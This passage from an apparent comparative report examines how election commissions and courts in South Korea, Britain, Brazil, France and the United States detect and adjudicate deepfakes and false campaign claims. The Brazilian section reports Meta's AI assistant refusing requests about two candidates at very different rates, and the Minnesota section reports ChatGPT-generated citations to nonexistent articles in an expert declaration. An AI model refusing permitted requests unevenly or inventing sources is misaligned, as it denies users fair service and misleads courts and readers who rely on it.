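The clearest reversal of the commission involved posts unrelated to AI. On 13 April 2020, two days before a general election, its Daejeon branch asked the operator of an online community for women to delete three posts. The branch relied on a rule against insulting a region or gender for campaign purposes in connection with a party or candidate. The operator sued and lost in the Daejeon High Court in 2023. On 11 December 2025, South Korea's Supreme Court (2025) unanimously overturned that decision, held that none of the posts had broken the rule, and sent the case back.

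All three posts contained crude insults, but the commission had misread their targets:

- One urged people to vote for right-wing parties. The gendered insults in it were aimed at members of the community and at a speaker in some videos.
- Another attacked journalists for singling out two female candidates in a story about candidates with criminal records.
- The last raged at an unidentified man who had thrown a stone at a party member campaigning for a candidate.

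The judges held that an insult must directly concern the party or candidate, in a way that could affect the election. They also found that the posts about the journalists and the stone-thrower were not campaigning. They defined campaigning as active, planned conduct that an outside observer could objectively recognise as aimed at getting a particular candidate elected or defeated.

Article 82-8 also applies only to campaigning. If courts define campaigning the same way under that article, a realistic AI video that expresses anger about an incident during a campaign may be legal, and the commission could not determine this with a detector. The operator waited nearly five years and eight months for this ruling. Someone whose video is removed a week before a vote can expect no practical benefit from an appeal, though a ruling may guide the commission in later elections.

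### The British pilot

The Electoral Commission is an independent body that oversees elections and regulates political finance in the UK. From April to June 2026 it ran a pilot to detect deepfakes around the 7 May elections in England, Scotland and Wales, with help from a Home Office innovation unit. According to its launch statement, the pilot covered audio and video intended to mislead voters about the electoral process or to depict candidates falsely. A human analyst would review every suspected deepfake before the commission acted. The commission could then refer the item to the police or ask a platform to remove it.

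The UK commission took its model case from Ireland. In October 2025, days before the presidential election there, a deepfake showed the candidate Catherine Connolly announcing that she was withdrawing and that the vote was cancelled. It urged her supporters not to vote. Connolly went on to win. The commission's chief executive, Vijay Rangarajan, said that a similar video in Britain would "move a significant amount of votes".

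*UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours* (Ball, 2026) reported the results Rangarajan gave at a panel in October 2026. The AI system analysed about three million posts and flagged 147, or roughly one in 20,000. Staff reviewed all 147 and judged ten "really quite misleading", and the commission referred those ten to social media companies or the police. Rangarajan said the posts had not had much effect.

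Staff therefore set aside 93% of the flags. Some of those items may have been synthetic but harmless, such as obvious jokes, so 93% is not the software's error rate. The results also do not measure how many fakes the system missed among the other posts. Still, they show how much a human reviewer can change the outcome. If the commission had asked for the removal of everything the system flagged, it would have acted against 137 items that its staff did not think worth referring.

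Surveys suggest that far more people encounter such material than ten items would imply. *Almost one in three voters saw 'deepfake' AI content of candidates* (Lepper, 2026) reports that 30% of voters saw AI-generated material about a candidate or politician before the May local elections. *Big Tech is failing our democracy* (Monaghan, 2026) cites a survey after the elections in England in which one in ten had seen a deepfake. The first survey asked about any AI-generated clip or image, including harmless ones. People are also poor at recognising deepfakes, so neither survey is a reliable count.

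### Warning candidates within three hours

The commission wants to use the system to warn candidates and parties about significant deepfakes within three hours of posting. The software would scan posts as they appear. Staff would review the flagged posts and, if one met their thresholds, notify the people affected. Rangarajan chose three hours because a post takes about that long to go viral. He called the approach "perpetrator neutral" because it doesn't depend on finding the maker, which usually takes weeks or months, by which time the election is over.

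India gives platforms the same three hours to delete a post after an official order. In the British plan, the candidate gets the warning and decides what to do. A mistaken warning does not harm the person who posted the video unless the commission also refers the item to a platform or the police. The candidate also knows better than any detector whether he or she said the words. But a candidate embarrassed by a genuine recording could show the warning to journalists as proof that the recording was fake. The commission could reduce that risk by describing its warnings as unconfirmed.

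Rangarajan said it was not the commission's role to arbitrate between candidates' rival campaign claims. It would focus on statements that could undermine the running of the election. The Connolly video is that kind of statement, because election officials know whether a candidate has withdrawn and whether the vote is going ahead, so they can call the video false without testing the file.

The pilot's scope was wider than that, as its launch statement also mentioned fake audio of a candidate making offensive remarks. Officials have no special knowledge of what a candidate said in private, so in such a case they would depend on the software, an analyst's judgement and the candidate's denial. The Korean commission faces the same difficulty whenever it uses the false-facts offence, which can lead to a deletion request or a criminal complaint.

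### Calls for stronger British powers

In January 2026 the British commission was seeking legally enforceable takedown powers, according to the Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026). Existing law is limited. PoliticsHome quotes Emily Darlington, a Labour MP, who said that the commission "doesn't really have a remit online" and that the Online Safety Act does not cover elections. In October 2025 a deepfake falsely showed the Conservative MP George Freeman defecting to Reform UK. He reported it to the Metropolitan Police, who said it did not meet the legal test for a crime.

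*Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians* (Mortimer, 2026) reports that the UK government has refused to ban deepfakes of politicians. During a House of Lords debate on an elections bill, the government said there was no "reliable" way of telling what is real. Given the poor record of detectors, this is a stronger objection to a law like South Korea's, under which a video can be illegal simply because AI made it, than to a ban on false depictions. People could establish without a detector that Connolly was still a candidate and that Freeman had not changed parties.

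Ball reports that Rangarajan told the October panel his own commission was not obviously the right body to monitor social media on a large scale, and that others could do it better if the commission could use their results. The commission already faces 30,000 to 40,000 cyberattacks a month. It also depends on the cooperation of social media companies, although Rangarajan believes it has detected signs of a platform's algorithm favouring one political side at election time.

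He would prefer a "much more sovereign capability". It could sit in the National Centre for Information Defence, which the UK plans to set up to counter information attacks by hostile states (McConvey (2026), in *UK plans information defence centre as AI deepfake threat grows*). A centre with that purpose might overlook a fake made by a British party's own supporters. If it answered to ministers, it would also have to warn opposition candidates promptly about fakes that helped the government.

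## Judges who decide first: Brazil, France and American trial courts

In Brazil, France and the United States, a judge can make the first official finding, whereas in Singapore a judge sees a disputed post only after a minister has declared it false. Brazil's electoral court orders removals within hours, under rules it wrote. A French judge has 48 hours to rule and may act only against obvious falsehoods. American trial courts can take years over a case, but they can demand the original file and question the person who supplied it.

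### Brazil's electoral court

The Superior Electoral Court (TSE, from its Portuguese name) runs Brazil's national elections, writes binding resolutions about campaigning and judges election disputes. Three of its seven judges also sit on the Supreme Federal Court, the country's highest. Two come from the Superior Court of Justice, and the president chooses the other two from lists of lawyers that the Supreme Federal Court draws up.

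The TSE adopted its strongest measure against falsehoods, Resolution 23.714, on 20 October 2022, ten days before the presidential run-off between Jair Bolsonaro and Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. It banned sharing claims that were known to be untrue, or seriously out of context, and that harmed the integrity of the election. Claims about the vote count were the obvious target. Once the court ordered a removal in a reasoned decision, a platform had two hours to comply, or one hour from two days before the vote until three days after it. After that, it owed R$100,000 to R$150,000 (roughly US$19,000 to US$28,000 at the time) for every hour of delay.

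The court's president could also extend a ruling by the full court to other posts with identical content. Alexandre de Moraes, then the court's president, told reporters that this would need no new complaint or decision. The court's disinformation staff would identify the copies, according to Congresso em Foco. This saves judges from ruling on the same video hundreds of times. But a post that replays a false clip to debunk it contains the same footage, and a staff member rather than a judge would be the first to notice the difference.

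The prosecutor-general's office, the Procuradoria-Geral da República, challenged the resolution the next day. It objected that the procedure removed a level of appeal and left prosecutors out of cases they would normally start. The Supreme Court refused to suspend the resolution before the run-off and later upheld all of it, though one judge would have struck down part. Global Freedom of Expression's *Office of the Prosecutor-General v. TSE Resolution No. 23.714/2022* (2025) reports the majority's view that the constitution protects election results from the abuse of economic power, and that this protection limits free speech. This argument applies better to a well-funded network of accounts than to a single user who shares a rumour, but the resolution covered both.

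The Supreme Court was also less detached than most reviewing courts. Three of its eleven judges also sat on the TSE, and Edson Fachin, who wrote the leading opinion, had been TSE president until August 2022.

### The censorship dispute

The critics' best evidence is two cases from October 2022 involving Brasil Paralelo, a production company popular with conservatives. In the first, Lula's campaign wanted Twitter to remove a video about corruption scandals during his presidency. Judge Paulo de Tarso Sanseverino refused because he saw nothing untrue in it. Four of his colleagues overruled him and gave Twitter 24 hours to remove it. Moraes said the video manipulated true premises to produce "second-generation disinformation", according to Itabira Online.

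In the second case the court voted four to three to postpone the company's documentary about the 2018 stabbing of Bolsonaro until after the run-off, although the public had not yet seen the film. Cármen Lúcia, who joined the majority, said that censorship must not return to Brazil and justified the order as an exception lasting a few days.

Neither case required anyone to identify a false sentence. Zimpel and Marques, in *Ação Direta de Inconstitucionalidade 7261*, ask whether the Supreme Court's ruling on the resolution opened the way to prior censorship, which Brazil's constitution forbids. The objection is serious, because a court that may remove misleading arrangements of true facts can remove much ordinary political argument.

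The court defends its role by citing its speed and legal mandate. In TSE's *Boletim da Diretoria de Assuntos Internacionais* (2026), a judge explains that Brazilian law delegates rule-making on technology to the court, which can respond faster than Congress. An interview in Correio Braziliense (2026) adds that a forged video on the eve of a vote can reach millions of people in minutes, while removal orders and denials take longer and the damage may be irreversible. That is a good reason to act within hours against a false polling date, but a much weaker reason to remove a video whose individual claims are true.

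### From the 2024 deepfake ban to the 2026 rules

The 2022 resolution covered falsehoods regardless of how people made them. In February 2024 the court added a ban on campaigners using synthetic audio or video that creates, replaces or alters the image or voice of a person, living, dead or fictional, to help or harm a candidate. The ban applies even if that person gave permission. A candidate who breaks the rule risks a fine and the loss of the seat. In a case from the 2024 race for mayor of Fortaleza, over an AI-altered video on TikTok, the TSE called the ban "objective" and held that a fine applied.

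The court went further for the 2026 elections, unanimously voting on 2 March to ban new posts with altered content from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it (Richter 2026, *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections*). Under the TSE's published text, platforms must remove offending items immediately, on their own initiative or on a judge's order. Platforms that sell political promotion must also give advertisers a field to declare AI use.

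Artigo 19 (2026), a free expression group, warned about another provision, which reverses the burden of proof for irregular synthetic content. Normally the person who complains has to prove the breach, but under this provision the person who published the item has to show that it is lawful. A campaign can easily do this for its own advertisement by handing over the project files, but a voter who passes on a leaked recording from a stranger has no such files, even if the recording is genuine.

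### The Bolsonaro avatar

Brazil's electoral court defined deepfakes for the 2026 campaign in a ruling on a video that everybody agreed was synthetic. Jair Bolsonaro was under house arrest when his party, the PL, held its convention on 25 July. An AI-generated avatar of him with a synthesised voice endorsed his son Flávio for president at the event, according to Ribeiro (2026), in *Brazil's electoral court defines deepfakes. And lets one go*. The party streamed the convention on YouTube.

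Lula's party and two allies, which form a single federation, asked the TSE for an urgent order. They argued that the video was early campaigning and broke the deepfake ban. On 1 September the court refused by four votes to three, and used the case to set out when the ban applies. Terra's *TSE define critérios para deepfake em campanha* (2026) lists the three criteria:

- The content is synthetic.
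- It is realistic enough to confuse a voter.
- It creates or alters the image or voice of a person, who may be living, dead or fictional.

Stylised avatars, drawings and unrealistic caricatures therefore fall outside the ban, as do adjustments to picture or sound quality. The court also voted five to two to limit the ban to electoral propaganda, according to Meio News' *TSE define condições para conteúdo de IA ser considerado deepfake* (2026).

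That limit decided the case. Kassio Nunes Marques, the court's president, reasoned that a convention is a closed party event even when people can watch it online, and that a message of support to party members is not necessarily propaganda aimed at voters (quoted in Abrão (2026), *TSE forma maioria para não punir Flávio por vídeo de Bolsonaro*). The three dissenters replied that even if the video was lawful inside the hall, it became unlawful once the party broadcast it live on social media. One of them, Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, also rejected the realism test because he thought any synthetic content meant to help or harm a candidacy should count.

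The dissenters had the better argument about the audience, since a party that streams its convention on YouTube in an election year expects voters to watch. The realism test is easier to defend because it protects satire that nobody could mistake for a recording. None of the criteria depends on whether Bolsonaro really supported his son, which nobody seriously doubted. Under Singapore's ban on fakes of candidates, the outcome would have depended on that question, while the South Korean ban, like the Brazilian one, applies regardless.

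The votes split only partly along lines of political loyalty. Bolsonaro appointed two of the majority, Nunes Marques and André Mendonça, to the Supreme Court, and Lula appointed two of the dissenters to the TSE. But Lula had also appointed Dias Toffoli, who voted with the majority. More than 50 pending cases could depend on the definition, according to Jornal de Brasília's *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes e pode impactar mais de 50 ações* (2026). They included cases about fake endorsements and invented opinion polls.

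### What the fast procedure cannot test

Brazilian electoral courts had received 9,571 cases about disinformation and irregular digital propaganda by 1 October 2026, against about 3,400 by the same point in 2022 (Spagnuolo (2026), in *Processos sobre desinformação e propaganda digital triplicam nas eleições de 2026*). Their share of the caseload rose from 4.1% to 11.4%. Those shares imply roughly 84,000 cases in all in 2026 and 83,000 in 2022, so the increase came mostly from a change in what Brazilians sued about rather than from more lawsuits overall.

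Most of these cases concern ordinary rule-breaking, such as illegally promoted posts, and far fewer concern deepfakes. Researchers counted 403 electoral decisions on deepfakes since 2020, with a rise of 356% in 2026, according to Correio do Povo's *Decisões sobre deepfakes na Justiça Eleitoral crescem 356% em 2026* (2026). These counts do not show how many of the decisions were wrong.

Judges handle most complaints through a summary procedure that allows little evidence. In one such case, Lula's coalition accused Meta of restricting the reach of the coalition's posts and failing to label synthetic content, among other things. The court gave Meta 17 orders, including one to check the labels on 1,204 posts. On 10 November it unanimously fined the company R$7.5 million for complying late and incompletely (Richter, 2026, *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir decisão nas eleições*).

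In TSE's *Representação nº 0602746-69.2026.6.00.0000* (2026), the judges explain that the summary procedure does not allow expert examination or complex technical evidence, so the complainant must submit proof with the complaint. Meta's data showed that, before corrections, its AI assistant had refused 24.7% of requests about one candidate and 98.1% of requests about the other. The court could not decide whether Meta had meant to favour anyone, because that would have required stronger proof than the procedure could gather.

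A leaked phone call that a candidate calls fake would raise the same problem, because the judge could not order a forensic test and would have to rely on whatever the two sides attached to their filings. Brazil has a fuller procedure for abuse of power, in which judges gather evidence at length and can remove a winner from office. Twelve such cases were pending over the presidential race in October 2026. Lawyers close to the campaigns expected rulings nearer to the 2030 election, according to Meio News' *TSE bate recorde com 804 ações na reta final do 2º turno* (2026).

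### France: 48 hours and obvious falsehoods

France's law of 22 December 2018 against the manipulation of information created an emergency procedure for national and European votes. It is available from three months before the first day of the month of the election until the vote. The public prosecutor, a candidate, a party or anyone else with a legal interest can go to a judge in Paris, who must rule within 48 hours. If the ruling is appealed, the appeal court has another 48 hours. The judge can order a platform or internet provider to take any proportionate step that stops the falsehood from spreading, including removal.

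The claim must be an inaccurate or misleading allegation of fact that could distort the vote. Someone must also be spreading it deliberately, on a massive scale and by artificial or automated means, such as paid promotion or networks of bots. Both deepfakes and typed rumours could meet these conditions.

The Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws before they take effect, narrowed the power further in December 2018. It excluded opinions, parodies, partial inaccuracies and simple exaggerations. A judge may act only if the allegation is manifestly inaccurate or misleading and the risk to the vote is also manifest. An item therefore stays up if its falsity is not obvious within 48 hours. Brazil's court gave itself much more discretion in the Brasil Paralelo cases.

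The first case under the law challenged a tweet by a government minister. On 1 May 2019 protesters entered the grounds of the Pitié-Salpêtrière hospital in Paris. The interior minister, Christophe Castaner, tweeted that people had attacked the hospital and assaulted its staff. Video and hospital workers' accounts soon contradicted him, and he conceded that he should not have used the word "attack". Two Communist politicians, the MEP Marie-Pierre Vieu and the senator Pierre Ouzoulias, asked the court to make Twitter remove the tweet before the European elections.

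The judge refused on 17 May. Castaner had exaggerated a real event, since protesters did enter the grounds. The politicians had not shown that anyone spread the tweet artificially. Because the press had already challenged the minister's account, voters could make up their own minds.

The case shows one advantage of letting anyone with an interest start proceedings, since critics could not have used Singapore's POFMA against a minister's tweet. But a law that does not cover false posts shared by hand by real people will miss much election disinformation. The three-month limit excludes more. The window for the presidential election due in April 2027 opens on 1 January, so the procedure could not be used against the fake riot footage of October 2026.

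### How an American trial court tests an exhibit

An American trial judge decides whether a jury may see a video. Judges do not usually rule on whether a video may circulate, and the First Amendment, which protects free speech, would make that difficult. Under Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering an exhibit must produce enough evidence for a reasonable juror to find that it is what the party claims. A witness who says "I filmed this" is usually enough. The other side can then argue that the exhibit is fake, and the jury decides whom to believe. Most state courts have similar rules.

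In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* (2025), a judge in Alameda County, California, found that the plaintiffs had submitted deepfaked testimony. Ariel and Maridol Mendones, who represented themselves, were suing a property company in a housing dispute. To win without a trial, they filed video that appeared to show a witness supporting their account. The witness was a real woman who also appeared in a genuine exhibit.

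On 9 September 2025 Judge Victoria Kolakowski permanently dismissed a lawsuit after concluding that the plaintiffs had submitted AI-generated testimony. She had noticed that the woman in the recording spoke in a monotone, disjointed voice. The woman's face was fuzzy and showed little emotion, and every few seconds she twitched and repeated the same expressions. The dismissal was a terminating sanction, which ends a case as punishment for misconduct. Kolakowski thought a fine would be too weak, but she declined to refer the plaintiffs for prosecution. They asked her to reconsider, arguing that she had suspected AI but not proved it, and she refused in November.

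Her conclusion looks sound, since the plaintiffs never gave a convincing account of how they had made the video. But her method depended on visible flaws that better generators no longer leave. A more realistic fake of the same witness might have gone undetected, unless the defendants had found the woman and asked her about it.

### Proposed rules 901(c) and 707

Two proposals would change how federal courts handle AI evidence. A draft Rule 901(c) deals with who must prove what when one side says that the other's exhibit is a fabrication. It has two steps:

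1. The party who alleges fabrication must produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI made all or part of the item. A bare accusation does not count.
2. If that party succeeds, the side offering the item must persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. Otherwise the jury never sees it.

Suppose an employee has a recording of a manager making a threat, and the manager says it is a voice clone. Today the employee's own testimony would normally be enough to get the recording before the jury. Under the draft, that testimony would still be enough if the manager offered only a denial. If the manager produced an expert who had found signs of synthesis, the employee would have to persuade the judge that the recording is genuine, perhaps by handing over the phone.

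The first step targets the liar's dividend, which has already reached the courts. In *Huang v. Tesla*, a lawsuit over a fatal crash, Tesla's lawyers suggested in 2023 that public recordings of Elon Musk might be deepfakes. The judge called the argument deeply troubling because it would let any famous person disown what they had said in public. The second step is more controversial because it moves a question of fact from the jury to the judge. Its supporters answer that jurors may not be able to put a convincing fake out of their minds.

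The proposed Rule 707 would cover machine output, such as a detector's score, when a party offers it without an expert witness. A judge could admit that output only if it met the standard for expert testimony in Rule 702, which requires sufficient data and a reliable method that has been reliably applied. The 65% score that Taiwanese police obtained for the blurred hotel video would probably fail that standard. The party offering the score would have to show how often the detector is right on footage of that quality.

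Neither rule was in force in December 2026. The judges, lawyers and academics on the federal judiciary's evidence committee decided in May 2025 to keep 901(c) in reserve, since courts had seen few disputed deepfakes and existing rules seemed adequate. The judiciary published Rule 707 for public comment from August 2025 to February 2026, although the Justice Department's representative had voted against publishing it. Rule 707 needs the Supreme Court's approval, and Congress must have time to block it, so it could not take effect before December 2027.

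### What adversarial procedure gains and costs

In adversarial procedure, each side presents its own evidence and challenges the other's before a neutral judge. Courts don't publish error rates for their findings on whether content is AI-generated, so the argument that this procedure is accurate rests on how it works. Each party has a reason to look for flaws that an official or a moderator might miss. An American litigant can demand the original file, inspect the phone that supposedly recorded it and question witnesses under oath. A party who lies risks losing the case, as the Mendones plaintiffs did, or being prosecuted for perjury.

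These advantages depend on who the parties are. In Vieu and Ouzoulias's case the defendant was Twitter, which had no special knowledge of what happened at the hospital, and the minister who wrote the tweet was not a party. Brazilian courts have the same problem when the respondent is a platform and the poster is anonymous. By contrast, an American plaintiff who files a video has to answer for it personally.

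This testing takes time and money. The Mendones case began in 2023 and the judge dismissed it in 2025. A forensic expert may cost more than a small claim is worth, and a party without a lawyer may not know to ask for the original file. A year's delay is bearable in an employment dispute, because the recording matters only when the jury hears it. But a fake released three days before an election will have had its effect long before any expert reports. Brazil and France rule in time by giving up most of the testing. When doubt remains, a French judge must leave the item online, while the Brazilian rules on synthetic content can require the person who posted it to prove that it is lawful.

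## United States: constitutional limits on official findings of falsity

Unlike Singapore's ministers, American officials have no general power to declare online statements false. Federal courts read the First Amendment as protecting most lies about politics, and they are wary of official bodies ruling on whether political claims are true. Since 2014 they have stopped a commission in Ohio, two Minnesota laws on false campaign claims and two Californian laws on election deepfakes. Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes remains in force, but the courts have not decided whether it is constitutional. Congress avoided much of the problem in 2025 by passing a law on intimate images that depends on whether the person shown agreed to publication.

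### Why the First Amendment protects lies

In 2007, Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, falsely told a public meeting that he had won the Medal of Honor, the highest American military decoration. The Stolen Valor Act made that lie a crime, even if the liar gained nothing by it. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck the Act down by six votes to three.

Four of the six held that a statement does not lose constitutional protection just because it is false. The state may punish fraud, defamation and perjury, but those offences require more than a falsehood, such as a victim who loses money or reputation. The four also thought the government could use a milder remedy by publishing a list of medal winners that anyone could check. The other two justices applied a less demanding test and left room for a narrower law. Congress passed one in 2013, which covers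 only people who lie about medals to get money or another tangible benefit.

The three dissenters saw no value in a lie about a medal. But Justice Samuel Alito, who wrote for them, did not extend that view to subjects such as history and social science, where he thought it "perilous to permit the state to be the arbiter of truth". In the United States, a proven lie about politics may still be lawful, whereas Singapore's Court of Appeal protects a statement only until a court finds it false.

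### The Ohio Elections Commission

Ohio had an official judge of campaign claims for decades. State law made it a crime to publish a false statement about a candidate in order to affect the election, if the speaker knew it was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. The Ohio Elections Commission heard complaints. It had three members from each main party and a seventh whom the other six chose. A complaint made shortly before an election went through four steps:

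1. Anyone with personal knowledge of the matter could file a sworn complaint.
2. A panel of at least three commissioners met, usually within two business days, to decide whether there was probable cause to believe that someone had broken the law.
3. If the panel found probable cause, the full commission was supposed to hold a hearing within ten days. Each side could demand documents and testimony from the other.
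4. If the commission found clear and convincing evidence of a violation, it referred the case to a prosecutor. A first conviction carried up to six months in jail and a fine of up to $5,000.

In 2010 the Susan B. Anthony List, an anti-abortion group, planned a billboard accusing the Democratic congressman Steve Driehaus of voting for "taxpayer-funded abortion". He had voted for President Obama's health care law, and whether that law funded abortion was fiercely disputed. Driehaus's lawyer threatened the billboard company, which refused to put it up. Driehaus also complained to the commission. Less than three weeks before the election, a commission panel found probable cause by two votes to one.

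Driehaus then sought testimony from the group's officials, along with its communications with allied organisations, party committees and members of Congress. The two sides postponed the full hearing until after the vote. He lost his seat and withdrew the complaint, so the commission never decided whether the billboard was false.

The Susan B. Anthony List told the Supreme Court that the commission handled about 20 to 80 false-statement complaints a year, and Ohio did not deny that such complaints were frequent. That figure does not measure how accurate the commission's findings were. Ohio's attorney general, Mike DeWine, thought the process invited abuse, and he filed a separate brief against the law while his office defended it. He argued that complainants could time their filings to cause the most disruption, knowing that a final decision would probably come after the election, and could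 gain an advantage without proving that a statement was false.

In 2014 the Supreme Court unanimously held that the group could challenge the law without waiting to be prosecuted, because it faced a credible threat of enforcement. The Court did not decide whether the law was constitutional. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Ohio, struck the law down in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2016).

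The appeals court applied strict scrutiny, under which a state must show that a law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. It accepted that Ohio had a compelling interest in honest elections, but found several faults in the procedure:

- The commission might not reach a final decision before the vote.
- It did not screen out frivolous complaints before the probable cause hearing.
- The law covered trivial falsehoods as well as important ones.
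- It could apply to businesses that merely carried the message, such as the billboard company.

Ohio's best argument was that its process had strong safeguards. The commission was politically balanced, it needed clear and convincing evidence, and honest mistakes were lawful. But most of these protections mattered only at the final hearing. A complaint could do its damage earlier, at the panel stage, when two commissioners could give a candidate a headline to use against an opponent. A bipartisan commission is harder to capture than a minister's office, but candidates can still use its procedure against each other.

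The Eighth Circuit, the appeals court for Minnesota and six other states, had reached a similar conclusion in *281 Care Committee v. Arneson* (2014). It struck down a Minnesota law that made it a crime to publish knowing or reckless falsehoods about a ballot question. Anyone could file a complaint, and the court feared that political opponents would do so to damage each other. It considered public rebuttal the better remedy for false claims.

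### One parody video and three deepfake laws

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos as "Mr Reagan", posted a mock campaign advertisement in which an AI clone of Kamala Harris's voice called herself a "deep state puppet". He labelled it a parody. Elon Musk shared it on X without the label, and it drew more than 100 million views. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said that such a video should be illegal, and in September he signed two bills on election deepfakes. Kohls sued within minutes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, the non-profit firm that represents him. He also challenged Minnesota's older ban on election deepfakes.

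| Law | Whom it regulates | Who can go to court | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839 | People who post or share deceptive election media | Officials and anyone who received the item | Struck down on free speech grounds, August 2025 |
| California AB 2655 | Platforms with at least a million Californian users | Candidates, election officials and public lawyers | Blocked under federal platform immunity, August 2025; state appealed |
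| Minnesota section 609.771 | People who share deepfakes to influence an election | Public lawyers, the person depicted and injured candidates | In force; challenges pending |

Nobody disputed that Kohls had used AI. All three laws apply only to items that look authentic, so an adjudicator must decide how a reasonable viewer would understand the item, which a detector cannot determine.

### California: the free speech ground

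California's AB 2839 let courts award damages against people who spread realistic, digitally made depictions of candidates that were likely to harm the candidates' reputation or electoral prospects. It also covered fakes about election officials and voting equipment. Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California blocked the law provisionally in October 2024 and permanently on 29 August 2025, in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025).

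Mendez accepted the first part of California's argument, that the state had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes. The state had cited robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice and told New Hampshire voters to stay away from the 2024 primary.

The state then compared its law to defamation and fraud law, which the First Amendment allows. Mendez rejected the comparison because AB 2839 required only a likelihood of harm, not proof that anyone had believed the fake or suffered a loss. It also allowed any recipient to sue, whereas only the person whose reputation suffered can sue for defamation. He thought this would encourage malicious lawsuits, much as Ohio's open complaints procedure had.

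The law also punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that helped one, which Mendez treated as viewpoint discrimination. The bans in Singapore and South Korea cover flattering fakes too. A California law drafted that way would have avoided this objection but still faced strict scrutiny, because it would have applied only to election speech.

California next argued that parody remained legal if it carried a disclaimer. But the required text was so large that it would have filled the screen in many videos, and Mendez wrote that it "would kill the joke". The state also claimed that Kohls's work was parody that the law did not cover, but its earlier concession that a voter could have taken the Harris video for real weakened this claim.

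The closest question was whether a milder measure would work. The state's expert said that people remember deepfakes and that they spread too fast for governments to correct. The challengers' expert pointed to Community Notes, X's system of user-written corrections, and to X's chatbot, Grok. Mendez held that California had not proved these alternatives inadequate. This part of the ruling depends heavily on California bearing the burden of proof, because Mendez did not establish that such corrections reach most viewers in time.

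He suggested that a narrower law might survive if it limited lawsuits to candidates who had actually suffered harm, or banned only provable falsehoods about the time, date, place or manner of voting.

### California: the platform immunity ground

AB 2655 left the decision to platforms. They had to give Californians a way to report deceptive election content, answer each report within 36 hours and, close to an election, remove prohibited items within 72 hours. In other cases they had to label the item as manipulated. The law was milder than AB 2839 because it exempted satire, applied only if a platform knew or recklessly ignored that an item met the definition, and allowed court orders but not damages.

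Judge Mendez blocked the law without deciding whether it violated free speech. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law of 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post, and it overrides conflicting state laws. On 20 August 2025, Mendez agreed with the video site Rumble that an order to remove or label users' videos would treat the site as their publisher. An American state cannot make Section 230 protection conditional on obeying official notices, as India can with its own safe harbour for platforms.

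The challengers' appeal brief, Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026), also argues that platforms could not have made the required findings. Rumble receives about 12,000 hours of video a day and relies on human reviewers. A state legislative committee had itself warned that a platform would need to establish whether the person shown was a candidate, when the election was and whether the person had said the words. The brief is advocacy, but the committee's warning is hard to dismiss when the candidate is running for a small town's council.

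California appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, in September 2025. The appeal concerns only AB 2655. The challengers filed their brief in March 2026, the latest step the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute lists. If the state wins on Section 230, judges will still have to decide the free speech claims against AB 2655.

### Minnesota's deepfake ban

In 2023, Minnesota made it a crime to share a deepfake near an election without the depicted person's consent and with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. A first offence carries up to 90 days in jail and a $1,000 fine, according to FindLaw. A state or local candidate who breaks the law also forfeits the nomination or office.

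Kohls and a Republican state legislator, Mary Franson, asked for an order suspending the ban, and the Eighth Circuit refused on 9 February 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. The judges held that Kohls's videos were not deepfakes under the statute, because the parody label made clear that they were not real. He therefore lacked standing, meaning he had no sufficient injury of his own to sue over. Franson had standing because she had shared Musk's unlabelled copy. But she had voted for the ban herself and waited sixteen months to sue, and the court thought the delay justified refusing emergency relief.

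Kohls petitioned for rehearing even though he had been told that his videos were legal. In the petition, the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026) argued that under the statute only a video's realism matters, with no exception for a label outside the video. The concern is reasonable because Minnesota courts do not have to follow a federal court's reading of state law. The Eighth Circuit denied the petition.

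The state's best argument was that public rebuttal cannot keep up with deepfakes, and it submitted two expert declarations to that effect. One, by Professor Jeff Hancock, cited nonexistent articles generated by ChatGPT. According to the firm's page on *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), the trial judge excluded Hancock's declaration before any court had weighed it, which left the state with only one.

X brought its own case, *X Corp. v. Ellison*, in 2025. The judge paused its constitutional claims to await the Kohls appeal and took up Section 230 first. On 2 December 2025 she held that X lacked standing, because the law requires an intent to influence an election and X had no evidence that it ever shared deepfakes with that intent. X's own court papers suggested it was indifferent to its users' motives, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. X then amended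 its challenge, and Minnesota asked the judge to dismiss the amended version too, arguing that X still faced no credible threat of prosecution (Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*). The Kohls case is on hold for possible coordination with this one.

Minnesota has therefore kept its ban without winning on free speech, and such a win has become harder. On 20 August 2026, in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Ellison*, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit ruled against a different Minnesota law, which banned knowingly false statements intended to stop people voting. The Minnesota Voters Alliance wanted to keep saying that people still serving a sentence outside prison could not vote. State law lets them vote, but the group believes the state constitution forbids it. The court ordered a preliminary injunction protecting the group.

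The law resembled the kind that Mendez had recommended, since it covered falsehoods about the time, place and manner of voting and about who is eligible. The Eighth Circuit nevertheless applied strict scrutiny, as it does to any regulation of false political speech. It gave three main reasons for its decision:

- Minnesota could have sent calls, texts or emails to the people affected, because it has their contact details.
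- The law punished false claims that discouraged eligible voters but not false claims that encouraged ineligible ones.
- A judge could silence a speaker in advance on a mere "reasonable basis" for expecting a violation, and the order might outlast the election.

The dispute was unusual because the two sides disagreed about what the law meant. A false polling date is much harder to dispute, and a court might treat it differently. The ruling also leaves officials free to contradict a claim themselves, which the judges recommended.

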